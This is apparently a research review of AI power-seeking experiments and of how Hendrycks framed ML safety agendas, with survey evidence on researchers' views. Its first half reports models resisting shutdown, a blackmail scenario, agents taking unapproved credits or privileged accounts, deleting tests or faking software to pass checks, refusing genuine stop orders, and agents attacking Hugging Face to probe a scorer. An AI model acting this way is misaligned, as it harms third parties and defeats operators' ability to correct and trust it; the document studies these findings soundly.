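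Those rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's only to 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

The main alternative explanation is that the original instructions were unclear. The models had a task to finish but had not been told whether finishing it mattered more than shutting down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested this by also telling three leading models how to shut themselves down. The models stopped resisting, even when told that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive.

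This explanation fits the older argument. Russell's coffee-fetching robot doesn't value survival for its own sake either, and a model that blocks its own shutdown to finish some maths problems is in a similar position. The DeepMind result shows that a clear instruction can outweigh the incentive, at least for these models and this task. An operator would still have to think of that instruction beforehand, and of a similar one for every other shortcut that might help the model finish its work.

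Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. The models could do no serious harm in the experiment, it was a single study of one task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable for the versions with explicit instructions, but not for the original version, in which o3 and GPT-5 resisted most of the time.

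Researchers have also looked for ways to make models accept shutdown. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering*, a very small model must choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios. The paper tests whether adjusting the model's internal activity can move it towards "stop" without changing its answers to other questions. Thorstad argues that several solutions of a more theoretical kind would greatly reduce performance. Hendrycks and his co-author had expected power aversion to reduce performance similarly, although the artificial conscience lost few points in its games.

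The most widely reported shutdown experiment is also among the most contrived. Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario resembles a thriller, so the model may have been continuing the story, and it is hard to tell from such a test what it would do in an ordinary office.

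### Ordinary work with a tempting shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid these problems by giving ten models dull work and few hints. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent must stop a cloud service from running short of money. It can cut costs and ask for an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts include using someone else's privileged account or tampering with the controls that would shut a machine down.

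The researchers wrote eight versions of every task and ran each one three times per model, which gave 1,680 runs. They checked the state of the computer afterwards instead of relying on the model's account. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models took it in 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Because the versions differ in one respect at a time, the experiment also gives some idea of what drives the behaviour:

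| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The official procedure can't work | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| Success is described as critical | 0.0 |
| An existential threat is added to the critical stakes | −0.5 |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps | −7.6 |

Dramatic language had no effect, but a blocked official route raised the rate from 4 to 37 runs in 210. In the last row, which matters most for the theory, agents mostly left a permitted shortcut alone once it stopped being useful, so usefulness was part of the reason they took it. This is instrumental behaviour in the plain sense, but it falls well short of a general plan to gain power. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

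The 5.1% includes some cases that broke no rule, because the rules permitted the shortcut in two of the eight versions. The reported figures imply that those versions produced 18 of the 86 cases. Unclear instructions don't explain most of the rest. A review of the logs supported 83 cases. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document stating the limits. When the official route failed in the cloud-service task, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

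Reminders also helped in a follow-up where the official route was blocked. The two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer in a sealed environment. They defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires, which is close to the definition in the safety agendas. For example, an agent asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself permanent full access to the machine. A judge model read the logs and flagged such actions.

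The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags, leaving 40, or about 1.4%. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A warning that poor results would lead to termination didn't raise the average rate, which was 1% with the warning alone and 2% with no warning.

Some of the Gemini cases look more like confusion than power-seeking. The model could see the names of later tasks, and it sometimes started one without being asked, guessing from the name what the task required. This kind of misunderstanding can produce logs very similar to those of an agent that wants more control.

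The low rates also depend on what Azarm and colleagues counted. During some runs, they sent a security alert, with the correct code, ordering the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of these orders, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers put the refusals in a separate category, "resistance to goal modification", although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. If they had counted the refusals as power-seeking, the results for these two models would be much less reassuring.

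The refusals also have an innocent explanation. The alert arrived as an ordinary user message, and Claude reasoned that someone might have stolen the code. A bank clerk should likewise refuse a suspicious order over the phone. But the order to Claude was genuine, and the operator couldn't use it to stop the agent.

The two experiments are better evidence about ordinary use than the blackmail story, but both have weaknesses. Azarm and colleagues checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models tested. When they explicitly told a model to acquire extra privileges, the judge caught it in all 40 runs, but that shows only that it can recognize blatant cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used short tasks with no real users or lasting consequences, so a company can't use their rate to predict how often an agent would break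 the rules over months of work.

### Where gaming a score needs access

The 2022 list of hazards had separate entries for power-seeking and for gaming faulty objectives, but experimenters often find the two hard to distinguish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that researchers commonly measure power-seeking as a tendency to escape human control or to win by illegitimate means. In one of its examples, agents altered the board in a chess game against a much stronger program. This was cheating, but whether it was also power-seeking depends on how broadly one defines the term.

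*SysAdmin* scores gaming and power-seeking separately, and gaming was more common than power-seeking in the GPT-5 models. GPT-5.2 averaged 8.4% for gaming and 2.0% for power-seeking before correction. After failing for 15 turns to set up a server, it deleted the script for testing it, which is a way to game the score but also removes a means of oversight. When GPT-5 mini couldn't build a piece of software, it wrote a fake version that gave the answers the test expected.

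An incident in July 2026 combined the two on a much larger scale. While OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, based this on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. It had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading and said they were often unreliable, so the finding about motive is less certain than the fact of the attack.

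The agents gained unauthorized access far beyond what their task allowed, which is power-seeking by the usual definition. They apparently did it to get a better score without doing the task as intended, which is proxy gaming. METR's account of the motive doesn't require a lasting desire for power. The goal of a better score was enough reason to seek access to another company's systems, as Omohundro's argument would predict for almost any goal.

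A safety team that treats such a case only as proxy gaming will try to fix the scorer. A better scorer would have removed this motive, but an agent with another goal might want the same access. If the team treats the case only as power-seeking, it will restrict what agents can reach, which would have protected Hugging Face but would not have stopped the agents from looking for another way to cheat.

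## Which framing choices were made to win over ML researchers?

A researcher can run most of these experiments without believing that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks wanted to recruit ML researchers on similar terms. After "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" appeared in 2021, he summarized it in *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, an issue of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that the aim was to make the case for safety to the wider ML research community.

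In the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained how he and his co-authors had tried to do this. His comment is the best evidence about their framing because it gives their reasons. But he was only one of four authors. Many of the newsletter's readers were probably already worried about existential risk, so he had a reason to emphasize how well the agenda addressed it.

### The choices Hendrycks explained

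Hendrycks thought safety needed thousands of researchers and hoped that over a third of the ML community would work on it. Much of the discussion was then among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and he thought their community was too small to do the work.

Hendrycks and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) in their agenda. Hendrycks wrote that research exclusively about AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics and many researchers in industry. To avoid needless dismissal, they also left existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or called it "permanent catastrophe". Readers who knew the older literature could recognize the idea in that phrase, which others could take as a general warning.

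He also decided to offer researchers interesting problems and try to make safety work prestigious, rather than rely on "alignment philosophy arguments". Someone who doubts Omohundro's reasoning about drives can still start work immediately on a dataset with a score to beat.

Another choice was to keep near-term and long-term problems together. Hendrycks expected that ML researchers who wouldn't help with existing risks would be even harder to persuade about unfamiliar ones. He criticized people in AI safety who ignored near-term concerns or sneered at those who worked on them, and wanted them to welcome skilled researchers who didn't post on internet forums or consider themselves effective altruists.

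The agenda's examples suit this approach because readers can agree that they were disasters without accepting a theory about future AI. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading wiped a trillion dollars off stock values within minutes, and about the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

The agenda covered deep learning as well as reinforcement learning. Hendrycks noted that most ML researchers worked on data such as text and images and didn't use the standard tools of reinforcement learning. He thought researchers could often study the relevant safety problems better outside reinforcement learning's toy environments, although he expected that an existential catastrophe would probably require an agent good at making sequences of decisions.

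His last example concerns inner optimization, the possibility that training produces a network that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it for. The agenda introduced this idea through systems theory, the study of how the parts of a complex whole interact, because its authors expected that to be more convincing.

### What the problems stood for

Hendrycks's comment includes a list that connects each problem in the agenda to existential risk. Comparing it with the agenda shows how he could describe the same work in two ways:

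| Problem | Reason in the 2021 agenda | Reason in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | It warns operators of hazards and flags new kinds of misuse. | It helps to catch proxy gaming, deceptive systems and rogue systems. |
| Honest outputs | People can monitor a model better if it accurately reports what it knows. | Honesty is a way to avoid many treacherous turns. |
| Hidden functions | An attacker could plant a secret trigger in a face scanner that guards a building. | Finding hidden functions also helps to avoid treacherous turns. |
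| Adversarial robustness | Attackers can fool systems that look for intruders or malicious software. | A model that stands in for a human goal must withstand systems that try to game it. |
| Rare events | An unusual stop sign can make a self-driving car crash. | A sufficiently powerful model that goes wrong by accident could pose an existential risk. |

The difference is clearest for anomaly detection. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues compared future ML systems to nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They wanted detectors that rarely give false alarms, because operators start to ignore alarms that are often false. The dangers in that passage are accidents and malicious people. Similarly, in the passage on honest outputs, they complain that language models make up fluent explanations and give different ones when asked again, but they don't mention a system that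 hides its plans.

The agenda stated some connections openly. Hendrycks pointed out that it linked adversarial robustness to proxy gaming. The agenda also warned that people who can't tell when to trust a model may "cede too much control" to it.

The 2022 forum post gives both kinds of reason for working on honest AI. Hendrycks and his co-author began with treacherous turns, then listed some "other motivation formulations", including a sentence about human monitors repeated word for word from the 2021 agenda. They also called the idea of faithful outputs "a very easy sell to the ML community", so they knew which description would be more popular, at least for this problem.

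The choice of description could also affect the work. A team trying to stop a chatbot from inventing references and a team trying to catch a system lying about its plans could both say that they work on honesty. The first can check answers against a library catalogue, but the second needs cases in which the model knows the truth and would gain by hiding it. A detector that flags strange behaviour may also not catch a deceptive system that behaves normally. The agenda partly allowed for this by asking researchers to work out what it means for a model to assert its true beliefs, but a researcher who had never heard of a treacherous turn might still choose the easier test.

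### Their picture of the ML community

Hendrycks and his co-author explained their strategy more fully in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series. They admired the ML community's record of solving technical problems and thought the community could also solve many aspects of safety. They attributed its success partly to the way researchers turn a large goal into a small version they can measure, then improve the score bit by bit. For example, someone who wants a faster racing bicycle might begin by testing it in a wind tunnel. They therefore thought the first step on any new ML problem was to define a good metric.

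They thought the more theoretical kind of AI safety research was hard to expand, because its practitioners hadn't agreed on which concrete problems to pursue, and that it had so far given people who build neural networks little practical guidance. Offering problems instead of philosophy was therefore a way to attract researchers and to get the kind of research they thought would succeed.

They wrote that talk of AGI had not been respectable among ML researchers since the "AI winter", a period when interest and funding fell after researchers had promised too much. Researchers often derided discussions of superintelligence as science fiction, they wrote. "Safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words", though safety was becoming more acceptable through its association with uncertainty, adversarial robustness and reliability.

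That may explain the order of topics, although Hendrycks doesn't discuss it in his newsletter comment. The 2021 agenda begins with robustness, then covers monitoring and then alignment, so its readers met the respectable topics first. The forum post, which is openly about existential risk, begins with alignment. However, robustness was also an established field with plenty of work to build on, which would be a good reason to start with it for any audience.

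The series also helps explain the attention to deep learning. Hendrycks and his co-author used citations to estimate how large different parts of ML were. The leading conference on reinforcement learning and robotics had about a tenth as many citations as the leading conference on computer vision. An agenda written only for people in reinforcement learning would have missed most of the field.

They also thought a new method might soon replace existing reinforcement learning techniques and make any safety methods that depended on them obsolete. Datasets, a research community and a culture of caring about safety were more likely to last. This gave them a reason to recruit people even if the recruits' first projects turned out not to matter.

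Hendrycks counted about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS in 2021 as concerning safety, and he and his co-author wanted that share to exceed 30% across ML research. He based his description of researchers' attitudes mainly on personal experience, so it is good evidence of what he thought would put them off but weaker evidence of what did.

### Naming the risk in June 2022

By June 2022, Hendrycks was willing to put "X-Risk" in the title of a research paper. He and Mazeika defined the term and discussed it throughout, but they called the hazards speculative and acknowledged that people often thought the risk was unlikely.

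They still argued for precaution. They pointed out that people who work in intelligence and defence plan for threats that don't exist yet, and that COVID-19 had shown why rare but severe events deserve attention.

They recommended the concepts of safety engineering because dozens of industries had used them to run dangerous systems without catastrophes. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer from the oil and gas industry said he found the same approach especially valuable in Hendrycks's course. But he already had experience of engineering safety, so his reaction is weak evidence of how ML researchers would respond.

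Hendrycks and Mazeika now openly described problems such as anomaly detection in terms of AI going wrong. They hoped an advanced detector could identify rogue AI agents well before the agents did harm.

Hendrycks may have thought that ML researchers had become more open to the subject. Another explanation is that the readers were different. He and Mazeika offered the 2022 paper as a guide for safety researchers, who needed less persuading.

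He and others continued to use the more neutral agenda afterwards. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, an announcement on an effective altruism forum, directed readers to the agenda for an overview of the research areas and to the forum post for their effect on existential risk. On 28 May 2023, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of the agenda by Hendrycks. Its overview gave the familiar reason that safety matters more as ML systems become more capable and society relies on them more. Two days later, his organisation published its statement on the risk of extinction. The wording depended on the document and its readers, and there seems to have been no single moment when the explicit wording replaced the neutral one.

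### An explicit argument for power-seeking

In 2022, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Lawrence Chan of UC Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford took a more direct approach in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. The paper uses the term "artificial general intelligence" in the first sentence of its abstract and devotes a section to power-seeking.

Ngo and colleagues had a complaint about earlier writing on the subject. Most of it used abstract ideas from older kinds of AI, and the writing about deep learning was very informal and paid little attention to published research. They therefore assumed a particular method of training, in which a large network first learns from a great deal of data and then from people's ratings of its behaviour. Their argument about what could go wrong has four main steps:

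1. People reward what looks good to them. A model that knows what its supervisors want to see, and what they are likely to miss, could exploit their mistakes only when it expects not to be caught.
2. The model may learn goals that merely went along with reward. In one experiment, an agent needed keys to open boxes, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it kept collecting them even though it couldn't use most of them. Many real tasks require resources, so training might similarly reinforce a goal of acquiring resources.
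3. What a model learns can extend well beyond its training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, but it also followed instructions in French. A goal might likewise extend to longer periods and larger tasks.
4. A model with a broad goal that conflicts with what people want would have the usual instrumental reasons to seek power, and to behave well until people could no longer correct it.

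Ngo and colleagues connected these steps to experiments where they could. In a later version, they reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about topics such as its own architecture and training, and that it could tell whether news articles were too recent to be in its training data. This knowledge would help a deceptive model, but an honest assistant needs some of it too. These results are therefore better evidence that a model could recognize its situation than that it would use this knowledge to gain power. The second step has more direct support because the key-collecting agent did pursue the wrong goal, though only in a very simple setting.

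They accepted that reasoning about things nobody has cleanly observed calls for caution. But they thought such reasoning was necessary, because nobody can formally verify what a large network will do and new behaviour may appear with little warning. Hendrycks and his co-author, by contrast, wanted ML problems to begin with a measurement.

"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" argues openly about AGI and power-seeking in ML terms, so writing technically did not force Hendrycks and his co-authors to leave those topics in the background of their agenda. Their choice may still have been sensible, because they only needed each reader to find one problem worth working on, whereas Ngo and colleagues needed readers to follow an argument of several steps.

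### Was this candid enough?

A reader of the 2021 agenda could spend years on anomaly detection without learning that one of its authors valued that work partly as a defence against rogue AI. The work can be useful whatever the motive, but researchers also use an agenda to decide which problems are most important, and it is hard to challenge its priorities without knowing the reasons for them. Hendrycks and his co-author, for example, excluded privacy from *Pragmatic AI Safety*. Many people would count privacy as a safety issue, so the omission would puzzle anyone who didn't know that the aim was to reduce existential risk.

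In his defence, Hendrycks publicly explained his choices the same year. He wrote that he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection could reduce existential risk. In the forum post, he and his co-author said that much of the academic audience would not have been "receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The agenda also gave real reasons, since self-driving cars do misread signs and attackers do fool malware detectors.

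This is a good answer to a charge of secrecy, but a weaker one to the charge of giving different readers different reasons, because an ML researcher who didn't read the newsletter or the forum would still have seen only the reasons given in the agenda.

People who doubt that existential risk is serious have their own reason to want candour. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* criticizes a "pragmatic vocabulary" in AI policy that people use to avoid endless disputes about beliefs. It warns that ungrounded claims about future AI may then escape proper criticism. The same could happen with a research agenda, where sceptics might help build a field without getting the chance to dispute the idea behind it. The danger is smaller in research than in policy, though, because anyone can check whether a detector works, whatever its inventor hoped to use it for.

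### Would the main concern get lost?

Researchers who join a field for near-term reasons may keep working on near-term problems. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, researchers describe their review of peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with the risk of extinction, and the rest addressed other safety concerns, such as engineering problems and cybersecurity.

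Counting explicit mentions can't show whether that is dilution, because a researcher who followed Hendrycks's example and left existential risk implicit would be counted with the rest.

He replied to the worry about dilution by saying that safety needs a rapid series of small improvements, which he thought couldn't come from "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions". He also thought a larger community could make safety methods cheaper, so developers would be more likely to use them.

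This reply works best where near-term and long-term interests overlap. Better defences against malicious inputs are useful to a bank today and might later protect a model of human values from being gamed. Power-seeking suited this approach poorly because in 2021 there were few present-day accidents to point to. A researcher who came to safety because of self-driving cars had many reasons to work on robustness but hardly any to work on power-seeking.

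Some critics of the focus on existential risk would not regard dilution as a loss. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction from a rogue AI extremely unlikely. It argues that researchers can help reduce even this risk by working on tangible, pressing problems, without making existential risk an explicit global priority. Hendrycks recommended a similar approach to ML researchers, although he was far more worried about existential risk. A neutral agenda can therefore win support from people who would never agree on one explicitly about existential risk.

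### Would ordinary work get a safety label?

If safety research becomes prestigious, people can seek the prestige by renaming what they already do. Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed safety goals that can simply make models more capable. Because people prefer smarter models, training a language model on their preferences about summaries or computer code may mostly make it a better product, even if it sounds like teaching the model human values. A model can also become more truthful just by getting more answers right.

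They suggested that researchers pursue narrower goals. Researchers could study honesty (whether a model asserts what it believes) instead of truthfulness in general, and lasting values such as friendship and wellbeing instead of tastes in summaries. The 2021 agenda had already focused on cases where greater capability could be expected to make systems less safe, or where safety problems were likely to get harder.

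The rule about also measuring general ability makes relabelling harder, but researchers can still choose which tests to report. *Pragmatic AI Safety* describes the same problem in ordinary ML, where researchers sometimes leave out a dataset on which their method did badly and reviewers don't notice. So the conferences and scores that Hendrycks wanted to use for safety could reward safety papers that achieve little. Independent tests would be a better check than tests researchers choose themselves.

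Hendrycks and Mazeika also considered the objection that safety research might give companies false confidence and lead them to release models sooner. They replied that many companies didn't have a safety research team, but that the community should watch for a false sense of security in future. This only partly answers the objection, because a company with a safety team may cite the team as proof that a model is safe.

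### Tactics or belief?

Not everything in the agenda that ML researchers might like is necessarily a tactic. A similar disagreement appears in the discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, which complains that ML researchers' public tone seems far too calm, given the risks that many of them say they believe in. One reply is that cautious people aren't necessarily making poor strategic choices and may just have different views about what the evidence supports.

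One way to tell which framing choices were made only to persuade sceptics is to look at what Hendrycks wrote for readers who already shared his concern, since he had no need to repeat those choices there.

His preference for deep learning passes this test. He defended it in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, and he had chosen the subject for his PhD when most of the safety community was working on reinforcement learning. The series also presents the systems view as one of its three main principles, so he believed in it as well as finding it persuasive. He also continued to recommend adversarial robustness and gave a technical reason why it mattered for existential risk.

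Hendrycks's avoidance of "AGI" and "existential risk" fails the test, because both terms appear freely in the series. He can't have avoided them for lack of concern, since he had gone into AI research to reduce existential risk. His three co-authors on the agenda may have held different views, and neutral wording may have been what all four could accept. But Hendrycks's explanation was about readers, so these choices were at least partly tactical.

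Power-seeking is harder to classify. It had only a sentence in the 2021 agenda and came first in the forum post a year later. It is more likely that Hendrycks did not yet think of it as a separate research problem in 2021 than that the agenda played it down for ML researchers. His list in the newsletter doesn't mention power-seeking either, even though he was writing for people who would have welcomed it. The agenda was also meant to present problems that were ready for research, and there was no established way to measure an AI system's power.

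## Did ML researchers accept the framing?

Hendrycks's picture of what would put ML researchers off came mainly from personal experience. At the end of 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns published some ratings from researchers themselves, in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). They gave eight short introductions to AI safety to about 28 people, whom they had picked at random from the authors of papers at three leading ML conferences. Each person rated every item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into one order:

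| Place | Author | Text or talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | "More Is Different for AI" |
| 2 | Vael Gates | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" |
| 4 | John Schulman | "Frequent arguments about alignment" |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | "Of Myths and Moonshine" |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | "Current work in AI Alignment" |
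| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" |
| 8 | Joseph Carlsmith | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" |

Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking ranked last. Six months later, Hendrycks and colleagues condensed the argument it presents into three premises. Steinhardt and Schulman, who ranked higher, had both co-written the 2021 agenda.

The written comments also fit what Hendrycks had expected. Researchers disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence instead of speculation. Gates and Burns concluded that the field could use more collections of problems that ML researchers can start on immediately, a description that fits the 2021 agenda.

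But the eight items differ in content as well as style. Commenters on Gates and Burns's post pointed out that Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so his readers had little to object to. One guessed that a typical researcher would read him and carry on working as before. Gates's talk, which came second, is about alignment and existential risk throughout. It reports interviews with about a hundred AI researchers, so the audience heard what their own colleagues thought. This suggests that ML researchers would listen to an explicit discussion of existential risk from a source they found relevant, and that Hendrycks may have been more cautious than necessary.

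The same people read all eight items in a fixed order. They could see the authors' names, so Carlsmith's low score may partly reflect that he is a philosopher. Gates and Burns asked whether people liked and agreed with each item, not whether it changed their minds. One commenter wondered how "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" would do, but it was not among the eight.

### How likely did researchers think it was?

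AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has put questions about risk to far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports two of its surveys. In summer 2022, 738 authors from two ML conferences took part, 17% of those contacted. In October 2023, 2,778 authors from six publication venues did, 15% of those contacted. Only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so the results probably don't come from a small group of enthusiasts.

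In a 2023 survey question, about 650 researchers estimated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below "even chance". A single system anywhere in the world would have counted, so most of these researchers were not convinced that power-seeking would appear by default.

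Researchers who thought power-seeking unlikely could still take the danger seriously. Someone who gives it a 30% chance may reasonably give a resulting disaster a chance of several per cent. In the same survey, 47% of those who answered a general question gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents were asked about such an outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and 51% of them gave it at least a 10% chance. The second outcome is narrower, so it can't be more likely than the first. The higher figure must come from the wording or from chance, so small differences between such surveys mean little.

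AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent 19,874 invitations, got replies from about 10% and analysed 1,580 of the replies. The median answer to the general question about extinction had risen from 5% to 10%.

Across all versions of the question, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, this small shift was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. Individual answers also varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that they ranged from 0% to 100% in the 2023 round.

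For an agenda meant to recruit people, what researchers want to work on matters more than the probabilities they give, since a researcher may put the risk at 10% and never consider changing fields. Grace and colleagues presented survey respondents with Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Hendrycks had hoped that over a third of the ML community would work on safety.

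### Did they know the argument?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked more directly about the ideas behind the agendas. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded, again about 10%. Two-thirds were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The academics' average score on this question was almost the same as the whole sample's, so the high agreement wasn't due to the safety researchers in the sample. However, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which is possible if they think the risk deserves attention but less than it gets.

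Far fewer researchers were familiar with instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis about shared intermediate goals, than with the alignment problem (47%). Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that 21% "had heard of" it, which understates researchers' familiarity with the term.

About half of Field's respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, so more people accepted something close to Omohundro's conclusion than knew the term for the argument. This seems to conflict with the AI Impacts result on power-seeking, but Field's statement has no date, whereas AI Impacts asked about 2043. The AI Impacts phrase "attain power" may also have sounded more sinister than "self-preservation".

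Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

The survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four texts: an excerpt from Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid account of near-future AI, or an ordinary news article that avoided existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and responses to the four texts were similar. This counts against the idea that the right wording quickly persuades people, though reading one short passage is different from spending years with a research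 agenda.

### Workshops, grants and a public statement

The framing's influence is clearer in institutions. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on ML safety in 2022, and its organisers referred people to the 2021 agenda for a list of topics. This is modest evidence of acceptance, since a workshop needs only a willing conference and enough interested people.

Funding is a stronger sign of acceptance. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds much of the country's academic research, issued a call for proposals titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. Two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were partners in the call. It came after a year of negotiation, according to the forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*.

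The NSF synopsis clearly draws on the agendas. It begins with AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings", almost the same words as the opening of the 2021 agenda. The NSF asked for systems that are robust to extreme events and for ways of monitoring them for anomalous behaviour, which covers the agenda's first two research areas. It also excluded proposals that would make systems safer mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked researchers to make the same distinction in writing about capabilities externalities.

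NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards to 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. ExecutiveGov, a news site, describes work on safety-aware learning algorithms and on reinforcement learning that follows a specification. These are engineering topics, and a team could win such a grant without having heard of power-seeking, as the 2021 framing was meant to allow.

It is harder to tell how far NSF itself was persuaded. Part of the programme's funding came from Open Philanthropy, which already worried about existential risk and recommended a $5 million grant under its focus area of risks from advanced AI. Some academics will also write safety proposals if funding is available for them. NSF has since archived the programme.

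The best-known sign of acceptance was a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most respected researchers in deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement named extinction directly, whereas less than two years earlier Hendrycks and his co-authors had kept the words "existential risk" out of their agenda.

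Signatories choose themselves, so the list can't show what a typical ML researcher thought. Yann LeCun, who is about as eminent as Bengio and Hinton, puts the risk at effectively zero, as Field notes. The sentence also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so someone who worries only about terrorists using AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as someone who worries about rogue AI.

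By 2025, a main ML conference had accepted a paper with "existential risk" in its title. The references in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) list "Humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, as an ICML paper. ICML has a separate track for position papers, and accepting one doesn't mean endorsing it, but the reviewers evidently didn't consider the subject disreputable.

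### From power-seeking to loss of control

Later authors borrowed the agendas' categories unevenly. Two long publications of 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* and *Ten Hard Problems*, adopted the four research areas of robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Power-seeking isn't one of these areas, so a publication could adopt all four without addressing it.

The term "loss of control" spread more widely. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, used it as a heading. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

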